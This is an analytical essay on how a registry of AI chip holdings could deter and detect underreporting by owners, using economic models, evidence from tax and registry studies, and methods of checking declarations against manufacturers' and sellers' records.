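Complying with the stricter rules costs an owner C. Hiding hardware costs k, plus a fine F if the owner is caught, which happens with probability p. An owner therefore saves money on average by underreporting when C > pF + k.

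Suppose the stricter rules would cost an owner $20 million, hiding the hardware would cost $2 million, and the owner would face a 20 percent chance of being caught and paying a $50 million penalty. Underreporting would then cost an average of 0.2 × $50 million + $2 million = $12 million, which is $8 million less than declaring truthfully.

A regulator could change that by catching more false declarations or by punishing them more heavily. With a penalty of $50 million, an honest declaration costs less than a false one once the probability of detection exceeds (20 − 2) / 50, or 36 percent. If the probability stays at 20 percent, the penalty must exceed (20 − 2) / 0.2, or $90 million.

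If the stricter rules cost $100 million instead, the original penalty would not deter lying at any probability of detection. Even an owner certain to be caught would pay only $52 million for lying. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be above $490 million to deter lying.

A cost of $100 million is plausible. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, a licensing process that kept 12,000 chips idle for six months would cost their owner about $105 million in revenue.

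These figures apply if an owner that is caught pays only a fixed penalty and still avoids the cost of the rules. If it must pay both the $50 million penalty and the $100 million cost of the rules, a detection probability above about 65 percent is enough to deter it.

The model also assumes that the owner cares only about average cost. An owner that dislikes risk might be honest at lower odds of detection, and some owners would be honest whatever the odds. The decision also depends on the owner's estimate of p, which could be far from the true figure in a registry's first years, when nobody has yet seen how well the checks work.

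The model seems to predict far more tax cheating than there is. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) notes that tax compliance in rich countries is high even though audits are rare. One explanation it discusses is third-party reporting, since a tax office that already has an employer's record of someone's wages can spot a false figure without an audit. The probability of detection can therefore be higher than the share of owners a regulator inspects. A registry that inspected one owner in twenty could still catch most omissions if it had good sales records.

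### Which owners are tempted

In the example, p and k are fixed, but both should rise with the number of chips an owner leaves out. An owner who hides more chips has to explain away more purchases and electricity use, and rely on more employees to keep quiet. In their model of firms that hide revenue, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez similarly assume that the detection probability and the cost of concealment both rise faster than the amount hidden.

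As a simplification, suppose every 1,000 hidden chips add 10 percentage points to the probability of detection, up to 100 percent, and $1 million to the cost of concealment. The table applies these invented rates to owners of different sizes, who would all declare 9,999 chips. The stricter rules still cost $20 million, and the penalty is still $50 million.

| H100-equivalents held | Left out | Detection probability | Cost of concealment | Average cost of lying | Does lying pay? |
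|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,500 | 501 | 5% | $0.5 million | $3 million | Yes |
| 12,000 | 2,001 | 20% | $2 million | $12 million | Yes |
| 13,000 | 3,001 | 30% | $3 million | $18 million | Yes |
| 14,000 | 4,001 | 40% | $4 million | $24 million | No |
| 60,000 | 50,001 | 100% | $50 million | $100 million | No |

Lying is worthwhile only for owners with between 10,000 and about 13,300 H100-equivalents. To avoid the stricter rules by declaring only 10,000, an owner of 12,000 has to hide a sixth of its hardware, while an owner of 60,000 has to hide five-sixths.

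More owners would gain from lying as the rules become more expensive. If the rules cost $100 million, owners of up to almost 60,000 chips would gain. The table also assumes that the rules cost every owner the same amount. A fee for each chip would give large owners more to gain from lying, though an owner of a million chips would still have to hide 99 percent of them to get below the threshold.

### What bunching looks like

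If owners respond in this way, the register will contain more declarations than expected just below 10,000 and fewer just above it. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the declarations well away from the threshold, use the curve to estimate how many would fall just below the threshold without the rule, and subtract that estimate from the actual number.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez measured bunching among Spanish firms. In 1995 Spain's tax authority set up a special unit to monitor firms with revenue above €6 million. Firms above and below that threshold faced the same taxes and filing requirements, but the special unit had more auditors per taxpayer, and its auditors were more experienced. A firm that stayed below €6 million could therefore expect less scrutiny.

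The accounts of 285,570 firms that reported revenue of between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007 show a clear excess of firms just below the line. Firms in the affected range reported €94,000 less revenue on average, or about 1.6 percent. That average includes many firms that did not lower their reported revenue. Those that did lowered it by somewhere between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6 to 8.7 percent.

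In a registry with a threshold of 10,000 chips, the same proportional cut would be roughly 460 to 870 chips. The hypothetical owner would have to leave out 2,001, which is proportionally more than the typical Spanish firm leaves out.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that bunching below the threshold was stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops, restaurants and hotels. Sales between businesses leave more records, so extra auditors have more to work with, and firms have more reason to avoid them. Bulk purchases of AI chips also leave good records, so closer checks would work, and owners might try hard to stay below a threshold that triggers them.

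### Lying or buying fewer chips

An excess of declarations just below the threshold for stricter rules does not prove that anyone lied. An owner that planned to buy 10,300 chips might buy 9,999 to stay under the threshold, and its true declaration would add to the excess as much as a false one. Another owner might split its chips between two companies, which is legal unless the rules add the holdings together.

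Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez checked the firms' reported spending for signs of lying. If firms had stayed below €6 million only by selling less, materials and wages should both have been a larger share of revenue just above the line than just below it. The wage share rose at the line, but the materials share fell. This is consistent with firms below the line overstating their purchases and understating their wages, both of which reduce tax. The pattern is hard to explain if every firm was honest, but it does not show how much of the bunching came from false reports.

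In France, researchers could check companies' reported headcounts against a second count. French companies with 50 or more employees must follow extra rules, such as setting up a works council to represent staff and sharing profits with them. Far more companies report 49 employees on their tax returns than report 50. Several economists took this to mean that companies were staying small to avoid the rules. In a well-known estimate, Luis Garicano and colleagues put the cost of the rules at 3.4 percent of France's GDP.

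Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared the tax returns with payroll records, which list every employee for whom a company pays social security contributions. When they recalculated each company's size from these records, using the tax form's definition, the spike at 49 disappeared. Many of the companies that reported 49 employees had more.

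About half of companies with somewhat fewer than 50 employees reported fewer than their payroll records showed, and the share rose to about 70 percent around the 50-employee threshold. Companies with 50 employees or slightly more were especially likely to report exactly 49. The longer version of the study, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), found the same pattern, though weaker, among companies with more than 70 employees.

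Those companies hid a larger share of their size than the hypothetical owner would. A company with 70 employees that reports 49 leaves out 30 percent of them, compared with the owner's 17 percent. A possible reason, according to the model, is that lying about headcount on the French tax form carried almost no risk. Headcount generally did not affect a company's tax bill, so tax inspectors had little reason to check it, and labor inspectors used other definitions of size. Complying with the rules for larger companies, however, could cost tens of thousands of euros.

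Lying about their size also helped companies avoid works councils. About 25 percent of companies that declared just under 50 employees had a works council the following year or had tried to elect one, compared with about 60 percent of those that declared just over 50. When the researchers sorted companies by true size instead, the share barely changed at 50 employees, even though the law depends on something close to true size. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that this is because the declared figure was usually the only one that employees and unions could see. Stricter rules for chip owners could likewise end up depending on the hardware they declare rather than the hardware they own if officials consult only the register.

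There was almost no penalty and little chance of being caught, so the model implies that nearly every company just over the threshold should have lied. But underreporting rose by only about 20 percentage points, which suggests that many companies either did not want to lie or had not thought about it.

A chip regulator would struggle to use bunching even as a warning sign, because it would have so few declarations. The Spanish study had hundreds of thousands of firms, while a national registry might have a handful of owners near the 10,000 threshold. Suppose the regulator expected two declarations between 9,500 and 9,999 and received five. Chance alone would produce five or more about one time in 20. Even if underreporting caused the excess, the regulator could not tell from the count which of the five owners to suspect.

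Better measurement can also make bunching seem to increase more than it does. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learned by trial and error how close to a legal limit they could profitably go. Making the rules clear instead of vague raised the share of firms that were really just inside the limit from about 37 to 41 percent, but it raised the share the regulator measured there from about 28 to 40 percent. The simulation used assumed costs and payoffs, so these percentages do not describe any real market. They do suggest that if a government replaces rough estimates of chip holdings with exact declarations and then finds a cluster just below the line, the cluster may have been there all along.

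### Honest mistakes

Many false declarations will be mistakes. An owner might use the wrong speed for its version of the H100, forget a subsidiary, or leave out chips that were on a truck on the last day of the quarter. Counting employees sounds easier than counting chips, yet only 10 to 20 percent of the French companies reported exactly the number that their payroll records implied. But among companies with 30 to 70 employees, about half were within one employee of that number, and three-quarters were within three.

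A tendency to report too little is not necessarily a sign of deceit, because honest mistakes can also produce one. In the French figures, even among companies with 30 or 40 employees, which had no nearby threshold to avoid, more reported too few employees than too many. It is easy to leave something out of a count by accident, and doing so always lowers the total.

Askenazy and colleagues found stronger evidence of deceit in how the errors changed at the threshold. Underreporting by a given number was most common where it brought the total down to 49, and overreporting showed no matching pattern. A chip regulator could look for similar underreporting just below its own threshold. An owner that leaves out 300 chips and declares 41,700 gains little if the same rules apply at 42,000. If an owner leaves out 300 and declares 9,999, the regulator should ask more questions, though it still could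 not rule out a coincidence.

Mistakes become more likely when the form is confusing. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) studied California's public registry of data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal data about people they have no direct dealings with. Brokers must register and publish each year how many requests they received from people who wanted, for example, to have their data deleted. After the July 2025 deadline, the researchers visited the websites of all 522 registered brokers. Only 9 percent had published everything the law required, and 45 percent had published no figures.

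California can fine a broker $200 a day for failing to register, but it has no fine for failing to publish the figures. In the model, F is zero, so even the small effort of counting requests could be enough to deter a broker from doing it. But the rules were also hard to follow. Brokers had to give the registry figures from two years earlier, while their websites had to show figures from the previous year. The registry also turned blank answers into zeros, so nobody could tell a broker that had received no requests from one that had skipped the question.

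When the registry later released figures for the same year as those on the brokers' websites, the researchers could compare the two sets for 457 brokers. Only 27 had the same numbers in both. Another 77 had given the registry lower numbers than they had published. A broker would seem to gain little by giving the government a lower figure than the one already on its website, so many of these 77 seem more likely to have been careless than deceitful.

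A chip registry should distinguish owners who leave a field blank from owners with no chips, and every figure should refer to the same date. Otherwise, the regulator could spend much of its time investigating honest owners.

The European Union's reporting scheme for data centers shows how a registry can be incomplete even if no owner sets out to deceive the government. Data centers with more than 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use every year, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European industry association EUDCA. About 770 filed in the first round, roughly 36 percent of those that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*.

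The gap in reporting had many innocent causes. The EU published the detailed rules in May 2024 and set the first deadline for that September. Weeks before that deadline, most member states had not yet written the underlying directive into national law, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024). Operators in countries without their own reporting scheme had to report directly to the European Commission.

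Ireland had one of the lowest rates, supplying data on only about 18 of an estimated 123 data centers, or 15 percent. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* describes a European report that blamed the low rate on the country's data collection systems. Some operators may also have chosen not to report, but the filing rates don't show how many.

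Missing declarations also distort the overall picture a register gives. The figure of 87 percent renewable energy covers only the data centers that reported, and those with good figures may have been more willing to report. Similarly, if only a third of owners declared their chips, a government could add up those chips but would not know whether the other owners had half as many or five times as many.

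### When owners expect limits later

A government might try to get honest figures by starting with a registry that has no consequences for owners. This could work if owners believed that none would ever follow. But Convergence Analysis predicted that registration would make later restrictions easier to introduce, and owners who expect the same may still underreport.

Let q be the owner's estimate of the chance that the government will later use today's declaration to apply stricter rules. If the owner has to choose now, it expects to save money by underreporting when qC > pF + k. In the first example, pF + k is $12 million. If the stricter rules would cost the owner $20 million, it will underreport today if it thinks they are more than 60 percent likely. If they would cost $100 million, it will underreport if it thinks they are more than 12 percent likely.

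If the owner tells the truth now, lying once the rules arrive will be harder, because the registry will already hold 12,000 serial numbers and the owner would have to explain where 2,001 of the chips had gone. But an owner that lies from the start has to keep up the lie for longer, with more chances to be caught. Which approach is safer depends on how soon the owner expects the rules and how closely anyone checks the early declarations.

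Data center operators in Europe had good reason to expect that reporting would lead to rules. The 2024 regulation that set their reporting requirements described itself as the first phase of a rating scheme. The draft of the second phase, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), uses the first round of reports to set the boundaries between ratings. According to the draft, future laws will use the ratings to assess data centers.

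The Commission proposed the rating scheme in September 2026 and expects the first labels in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). It is also consulting on minimum performance standards until December 14, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Figures that operators filed in September 2024 therefore helped to shape a rating system within two years. An operator that expected its report to have consequences would have been right, but this does not show that any operator withheld data for that reason.

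Flexible thresholds can create the same expectation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that policymakers be able to change both the numbers and what they measure. This is sensible when technology changes so quickly. Spain left its threshold at €6 million, and the number of firms above it more than tripled in twelve years, mainly because of economic growth and inflation, while the number of staff barely changed. But if a government might lower its threshold from 10,000 chips to 5,000, an owner of 8,000 has a reason to underreport now, even though today's rules would not affect that owner.

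A government could promise not to use early declarations for later rules, but owners would find this hard to believe because a future government could break the promise. It would also be hard to justify if the registry is meant to prepare for those rules. It may be more realistic for the government to assume that owners will anticipate stricter rules, and to check the first declarations as carefully as later ones.

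### When owners declare too much

Some policies would tempt owners to declare more chips than they have. Suppose a government limits each owner's growth to 20 percent a year, starting from its first declaration. An owner with 8,000 chips could have 9,600 a year later. If it falsely declared 10,000, it could have 12,000. A subsidy for each chip would have a similar effect.

The SAFE AI Act's proposed power to limit the inputs to AI development could give owners a reason to underreport if officials based the limits on what companies already had. An international agreement that let each country keep a share of the chips it declared could do the same.

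The calculation is much the same as before, except that the owner now compares pF + k with the value of the extra quota or subsidy. Invented chips are usually easier to catch than undeclared ones, because an inspector can ask to see them. Exaggeration can still be hard to prove when the chips are real but the owner misstates their status, for example by declaring broken chips as working or counting an order before it arrives.

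A single registry could tempt some owners to overreport and others to underreport. If it limited growth based on declared holdings and applied stricter rules above 10,000 chips, an owner of 7,000 might exaggerate to gain room to expand, while an owner of 12,000 might underreport to avoid inspections. A regulator that looked only for undeclared chips would catch only the second owner. It therefore seems better not to base quotas or subsidies on unchecked declarations.

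### How far the evidence applies to chip owners

The evidence from Spain and France covers large numbers of mostly modest-sized firms, which are unlike owners with thousands of AI chips. A French company could report 49 employees instead of 50 without anyone noticing. The hypothetical owner's 2,001 missing chips cost about $62 million and use around 2.6 megawatts of power, and suppliers, lenders, accountants and technicians would know something about them. Both p and k are therefore likely to be higher than for the French companies.

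But chip owners may also have much more to gain. A works council costs a company tens of thousands of euros, while a delay in using a large cluster could cost tens of millions of dollars. No government has run a full compute registry, so it is hard to say which difference matters more, and the percentages from Spain and France are poor forecasts of how many chip owners would lie.

The low filing rates in Europe are also a poor guide to how many owners would file with a chip registry. The EU was trying to collect reports from more than 2,000 data centers through national systems that were often not ready. A national chip registry might cover a few hundred owners, and an official could call each one that missed the deadline. But officials can call only the owners they already know about. Gueorguieva and colleagues could study only the brokers that had registered. They cite research on four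 state registries, which found that hundreds of brokers on one state's list were missing from others, though differences between state laws may explain some of these gaps.

At a threshold of 10,000 chips, mid-sized owners are probably more likely to lie than the largest cloud companies. An example is a young cloud company with 11,000 chips, large debts and customers waiting. The largest companies have so many chips that nobody would believe a declaration of 9,999, and most have other business with the government that they would not want to put at risk. They could still gain by underreporting if fees or limits rose with every chip.

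Some of the French evidence should apply to chips. Companies were most likely to give a false number where it helped them avoid a rule, in a field of the form that officials rarely checked, and whether they had a works council matched the false number. There is little reason to expect chip owners to be more honest under the same conditions. Askenazy and colleagues could expose the false numbers only because France also had a payroll record for each employee, which companies could not easily manipulate. To expose false declarations of chips, a regulator would need a count of each owner's hardware that did not come from the owner.

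## Checking declarations against manufacturers' and sellers' records

The hypothetical owner bought its 2,001 undeclared chips from a seller that probably kept an invoice. If sellers must also report their sales to the registry, the regulator can compare those reports with the owner's declaration without visiting a data center. This is the strongest of the inexpensive checks because the seller recorded the sale for its own accounts, usually before the owner decided what to declare, and has nothing to gain if the owner later leaves chips out. The owner could hide the purchase only by persuading the seller to falsify its records too.

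### What tax offices have learned

The best-known evidence for third-party reporting comes from Denmark. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyzes an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the other half. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people in both halves.

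The audits found an evasion rate of less than 1 percent on income that an employer, bank or other third party had already reported, and about 40 percent on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income reported by third parties, almost all of which was already declared correctly. Kleven and colleagues concluded that most Danes paid what they owed because they were unable to cheat successfully.

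The two rates may partly reflect who earns each type of income, since someone who wants to cheat may prefer self-employment to a salary. Chip owners could make a similar choice. A large server maker has a record of the new chips it sells, much as an employer has a record of the salaries it pays, but a used chip bought from a private seller may leave no such record. An owner planning to hide 2,001 chips would try to choose ones that no seller had reported.

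A second report also achieves little if nobody acts on it. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies Ecuador, where the tax authority had collected digital records of firms' purchases since 2007 but had rarely compared them with tax returns. In 24 percent of filings by incorporated firms, declared revenue was lower than the total reported by customers, card companies, customs and banks. Few firms declared exactly the third-party total, which suggests that firms ignored records they did not expect anyone to check.

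In 2011 and 2012 the authority sent almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct old returns. Only 10 to 20 percent did so. Some notices never reached the right person, but most firms simply failed to respond, and legal constraints made it hard to prosecute them.

When the notice included the authority's own figure, firms that filed a correction raised their declared revenue by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy, and 36 percent of them matched the figure exactly. When it didn't, they raised declared revenue by only 36 cents per dollar. The authority left the figure out of the first round of notices and included it in later ones, so other differences between the rounds may explain some of the gap. The firms also claimed 96 cents in extra costs for every dollar of extra revenue, so their taxable profit hardly changed. They most often added the costs under "Other Administrative Costs",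 which is hard to check.

A chip owner could do something similar by claiming that it no longer has the chips. Faced with invoices for 12,000 chips, it might admit buying them all but say that it has scrapped or sold 2,001. The registry therefore needs third-party reports of disposals as well as purchases. The regulator should also ask for an explanation before revealing the sellers' total, because an owner who knows the total can repeat it. An honest owner will need to see the records eventually, since the seller may have made the mistake.

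### From the factory to the owner

An AI chip can pass through half a dozen companies before it reaches its owner. A factory makes the processor, and a packaging company joins it to stacks of fast memory. The chip's designer, usually Nvidia, sells the finished chip to a server maker, which may sell the server through a distributor and a reseller.

| Step | Who could report | What the report adds | Where the trail weakens |
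|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Chip factory | Number of processors made for each designer | Some processors fail later tests |
| Packaging and testing | Packaging company | Serial numbers of finished chips | Someone must confirm the destruction of rejects |
| First sale | Chip designer or supplier | First buyer of each chip | The first buyer is often a server maker |
| Assembly | Server maker | Which chips are in which server, and who bought it | Repairs and replacements change the contents |
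| Distribution and resale | Distributors and resellers | The final customer | There are many small firms, some of them abroad |
| Use | Owner | Location and status | The owner may want to underreport |
| Disposal | Next buyer or recycler | What happened to the chip | Private sales may leave no record |

The early steps are the easiest to monitor. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants run the process used to make most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, and that only three companies make the fast memory.

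A regulator can check the number of chips a packaging company reports against the amount of memory it used. If each chip needs five stacks of memory, a company that used 5 million stacks should have produced about a million chips. If it reported only 900,000, it would have to explain the other 500,000 stacks.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes making manufacturers report their output and sales to an international body. Inspectors would compare those reports with factory logs, customs and shipping documents, and purchase data from large cloud companies. Each chip would also have a custody record listing its owners and any transfers from the factory onward. The proposal is part of a plan to halt very large training runs, so it would give officials more power than an ordinary registry needs. The paper also notes that people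 could not keep the custody records by hand, because manufacturers produce millions of these chips a year. An ordinary registry that kept such records would have the same problem.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would track new chips from fabrication until they are installed in a declared facility, and would halt production at any factory where such tracking was impossible. For chips already in use, officials would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo. Domestic officials would see the full records, while foreign inspectors might check only samples.

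Scher and colleagues rate this kind of tracking as very useful to a government looking for clusters of 1,000 or more H100-equivalents on its own territory, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. The higher rating applies to the invented registry, whose reporting threshold is 1,000.

Chips become harder to trace after the first sale. Nvidia may know which server maker bought a chip without knowing who will use it. In Tavenner's October 2026 interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, says that each sale along the chain creates an opportunity for smuggling. American officials also find it harder to notice or stop a diversion because the chips come from factories outside the United States.

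A registry based only on sales would miss chips that companies design for their own use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and that its own TPU chips account for almost 4 million of them. But Broadcom helps make the TPUs and supplies them to Google, so it could report the deliveries. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs partly from Broadcom's revenue.

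### Matched transfer reports

For every transfer after the first sale, the registry can require both parties to report the chips' serial numbers. If a distributor sells 800 chips to a cloud company, the distributor files the 800 numbers with the buyer's name, and the cloud company files the numbers of the chips that arrived. A computer compares the two lists and sends any mismatch to an official.

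| Seller reports | Buyer reports | Possible explanations | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 chips | The same 800 | An ordinary sale | Updates the owner |
| 800 chips | Nothing | Late filing, lost delivery or a buyer hiding chips | Asks for proof of delivery |
| Nothing | 800 chips | Late filing, theft or an unreported sale | Asks the last registered owner |
| 800 chips | 800 with different numbers | A clerical error or swapped chips | Checks the chips |
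| Nothing | Nothing | No sale, or an agreement to hide one | Sees no change |

Matching buyers' reports against sellers' works best when the two have different interests. Carrillo and colleagues explain that in Ecuador, a firm must list its purchases from each supplier, with the supplier's tax number, to deduct them from its sales tax. The buyer therefore gains by listing a purchase that the supplier might prefer to hide.

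In a chip registry, the seller wants the sale on record because the chips stay on its entry until the buyer confirms delivery. A distributor that didn't report selling 800 chips would have to produce them if an inspector visited, so even a careless distributor has a reason to press its customers for confirmation.

Two cooperating companies can defeat the comparison by reporting a fake sale. The hypothetical owner could report that it sold 2,001 chips to a friendly company, which could confirm the sale while the chips stayed where they were. On paper, the friendly company would then hold more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, so it would have to file its own declaration, with an address where an inspector could look for the chips. If it reported selling them to someone else, the regulator could trace the same serial numbers to the next buyer.

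Sales to foreign buyers are harder to check because the buyer may have no duty to confirm anything. The regulator could ask for a customs record and proof that the chips arrived. An agreement between countries with compatible registries would be better, because the exporting country would remove chips from its registry only after the importing country had added them to its own.

### A national balance

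The regulator can also work out how many chips are in the whole country by counting every chip that suppliers have delivered and subtracting those that have left or no longer exist. It then compares this total with the declarations. The invented country's figures are below.

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Delivered to buyers in the country | 1,000,000 |
| Exported | −120,000 |
| Destroyed | −30,000 |
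| Should still be in the country | 850,000 |
| Declared | −790,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 60,000 |

About 7 percent of the expected chips, or 60,000, are unaccounted for. Some of this gap has ordinary causes, so it doesn't mean that owners are hiding all of them.

For example, suppose suppliers delivered 600,000 of the chips in the past year, or 50,000 a month. If owners typically declare a chip two weeks after the supplier records the sale, about 25,000 chips will be sold but not yet declared at any time. Suppose also that 80 universities and small companies have 250 chips each. They are below the reporting threshold, so they don't have to declare their 20,000 chips. That leaves 15,000 chips to explain, which is more than enough for a cluster above the regulatory threshold.

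The records will also contain errors. Suppose the typical error is 2 percent in the totals for deliveries and declarations, 10 percent in exports and 20 percent in destroyed chips. These errors come to 20,000, 15,800, 12,000 and 6,000 chips. If they are independent, they partly cancel out, so the typical error in the final figure is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(20,000² + 15,800² + 12,000² + 6,000²) ≈ 29,000 chips

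The 15,000 chips still unexplained are well within that error. Even the original gap of 60,000 is only about twice the error, so with these records the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4,000 to 116,000. Errors in the same direction would be worse, because they would not cancel out. For example, a distributor that regularly forgot to report exports would add to the gap every year.

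Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. They compare the material that should be at a plant with the material they can measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". At plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder, the difference is rarely zero, since no measurement is exact. If a plant processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms could go missing within the margin of error, which is ten times the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

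Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium powder because, like sealed fuel rods, they can be counted individually. If every delivery, export, disposal and declaration is recorded with serial numbers, the regulator can start with the list of delivered chips and remove those that were exported, disposed of or declared. If 60,000 chips remain, officials can identify each one and its last known holder, and correct the errors one by one. With totals alone, they would know only that 60,000 chips were unaccounted for and would have no obvious place to start.

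A balance of zero would not prove that everyone was honest either. If some owners hid 60,000 chips while others declared 60,000 that they had already sold, the totals would match. Comparing serial numbers would reveal which chips had been declared twice.

The national balance is also too coarse to catch one owner. The hypothetical owner's 2,001 chips are about 3 percent of the gap and less than 0.25 percent of the 850,000 chips that should be in the country. A government can use the balance to estimate how large the problem could be, but to find this owner, the regulator has to match records owner by owner.

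### What happens with real figures

The Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten use is the closest thing to a public accounting of the world's AI chips. It leaves about 4.5 million of 20.2 million chips untraced. Of those, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as one group, and 3.36 million to everyone else.

Koopmanschap and Barten present these figures as numbers of chips, but they appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI describes Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as about a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of around 20 million. It puts China's share of computing power at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, which matches 1.12 million out of 20.2 million. The difference matters for a registry because one fast chip can count as several H100-equivalents but has only one serial number. The figures also go out of date quickly, since Epoch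 AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

Most of the 4.5 million untraced H100-equivalents are probably not hidden. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of their owners, which it groups as "Other," but it says they include dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own hardware, projects backed by national governments, and scientific laboratories. One of them is CoreWeave, a cloud company that is known to own AI chips and has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity.

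Epoch AI estimated who owns the other 15.7 million rather than tracing individual chips. It started with estimates of total sales, then divided them among owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Nvidia, for example, has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but not how much each one buys.

Public figures for a single company's purchases can differ by more than the invented owner's entire holding. Omdia, an industry research firm, estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Meta had said that January that it planned to buy 340,000. The two figures differ by 116,000 chips, and Epoch AI notes that Meta never confirmed whether it had carried out its plan. Although Meta was not hiding anything, outsiders had to rely on a plan and an estimate because they couldn't see the invoices.

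Timing adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mostly counts a chip as sold when its supplier records the revenue. That can happen when the chip reaches a server maker, and installing it in a working data center can take weeks or months more. The figures also leave out stock that Nvidia and others have not yet sold.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that more research could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That seems too confident, because a known company can still keep chips at an unknown site, and the million is itself a judgment about what further research would find.

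A regulator that had suppliers' actual sales records, and required buyers to confirm them, should be able to do much better than Epoch AI.

### Where the records run out

Second-hand sales cause the most common gap in these records. The manufacturer's records identify the first owner, who may have sold the chips years before the registry began. The regulator can identify the next owner if the first kept an invoice, but may be unable to if the first was a start-up that has since closed.

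Old stock is hardest to check when a reseller has lost its records or never took serial numbers. The regulator can still compare the number of chips the reseller can account for with the original supplier's totals. If Nvidia's records show 5,000 chips going to a reseller in 2023 and the reseller can identify the buyers of only 4,200, the regulator knows that 800 are unaccounted for and who handled them last.

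A seller may also report every chip accurately but name a front company as the buyer, which leaves the regulator with the wrong owner on record. To find fronts, the regulator can look for buyers that share a delivery address, a director or a bank account. This will also turn up many honest companies, because AI companies often have legitimate reasons to use separate legal entities. Epoch AI notes that outside investors jointly own some of xAI's data centers, often through a company set up for the purpose.

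Smuggling may be the largest gap, though nobody knows its size. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI cites an earlier estimate, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, of more than 100,000 in 2024 alone. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s in total. These estimates cover different periods, so they do not necessarily conflict, but they vary too widely to be a good basis for a national balance.

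The estimates are uncertain because researchers start from smuggling already discovered and have to guess how much they are missing. Feldgoise says that indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. If those schemes had moved 50,000 chips, for example, the total would be 100,000 with half of all smuggling still hidden and 500,000 with 90 percent hidden.

Chips smuggled out of a country still appear in its delivery records, but nobody declares them, so they add to the unaccounted-for stock. Officials could spend months looking for chips that are already abroad. Chips smuggled into a country have neither a delivery record nor a declaration there, so they create no gap in the balance, and a government that relied only on its own suppliers' records would be unlikely to notice them.

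Sales records can identify a chip's buyer without showing where the chip is. Epoch AI's main figures exclude smuggled chips from China's total, although users can now switch on a separate estimate of them. Smugglers presumably got most of those chips from buyers outside China, so the main figures may still attribute them to other owners.

Third-party reporting fails most completely when a government is hiding the chips itself. If the state controls the factory, the seller and the buyer, none of their records are independent. This would not matter to a national regulator checking private companies, but it would in an agreement between rival governments. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, and outsiders can't use Nvidia's invoices to check Huawei's deliveries.

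Even when a country makes its own chips, foreign suppliers may have useful records of the machines and materials it bought to make them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore track chipmaking equipment and components, though these records can show only roughly how many chips the country could have made. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about tracing existing secret projects, because they expect even classified government programs to have bought chips through a traceable channel at some point. This seems reasonable for programs that use American chips, but less so for a country that can make its own.

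### Checking the owner with 12,000 chips

The invented owner consists of two companies, Example Compute and Example Research. If both bought all their chips new, in their own names, from sellers that report to the registry, the regulator's comparison would look like this.

| Record | Source | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered to Example Compute | Server maker | 8,800 |
| Delivered to Example Research | Distributor | 3,200 |
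| Sold to others | Buyers' confirmations | 0 |
| Destroyed | Recyclers' certificates | 0 |
| Expected holding | | 12,000 |
| Declared holding | Owner | 9,999 |
| Unexplained | | 2,001 |

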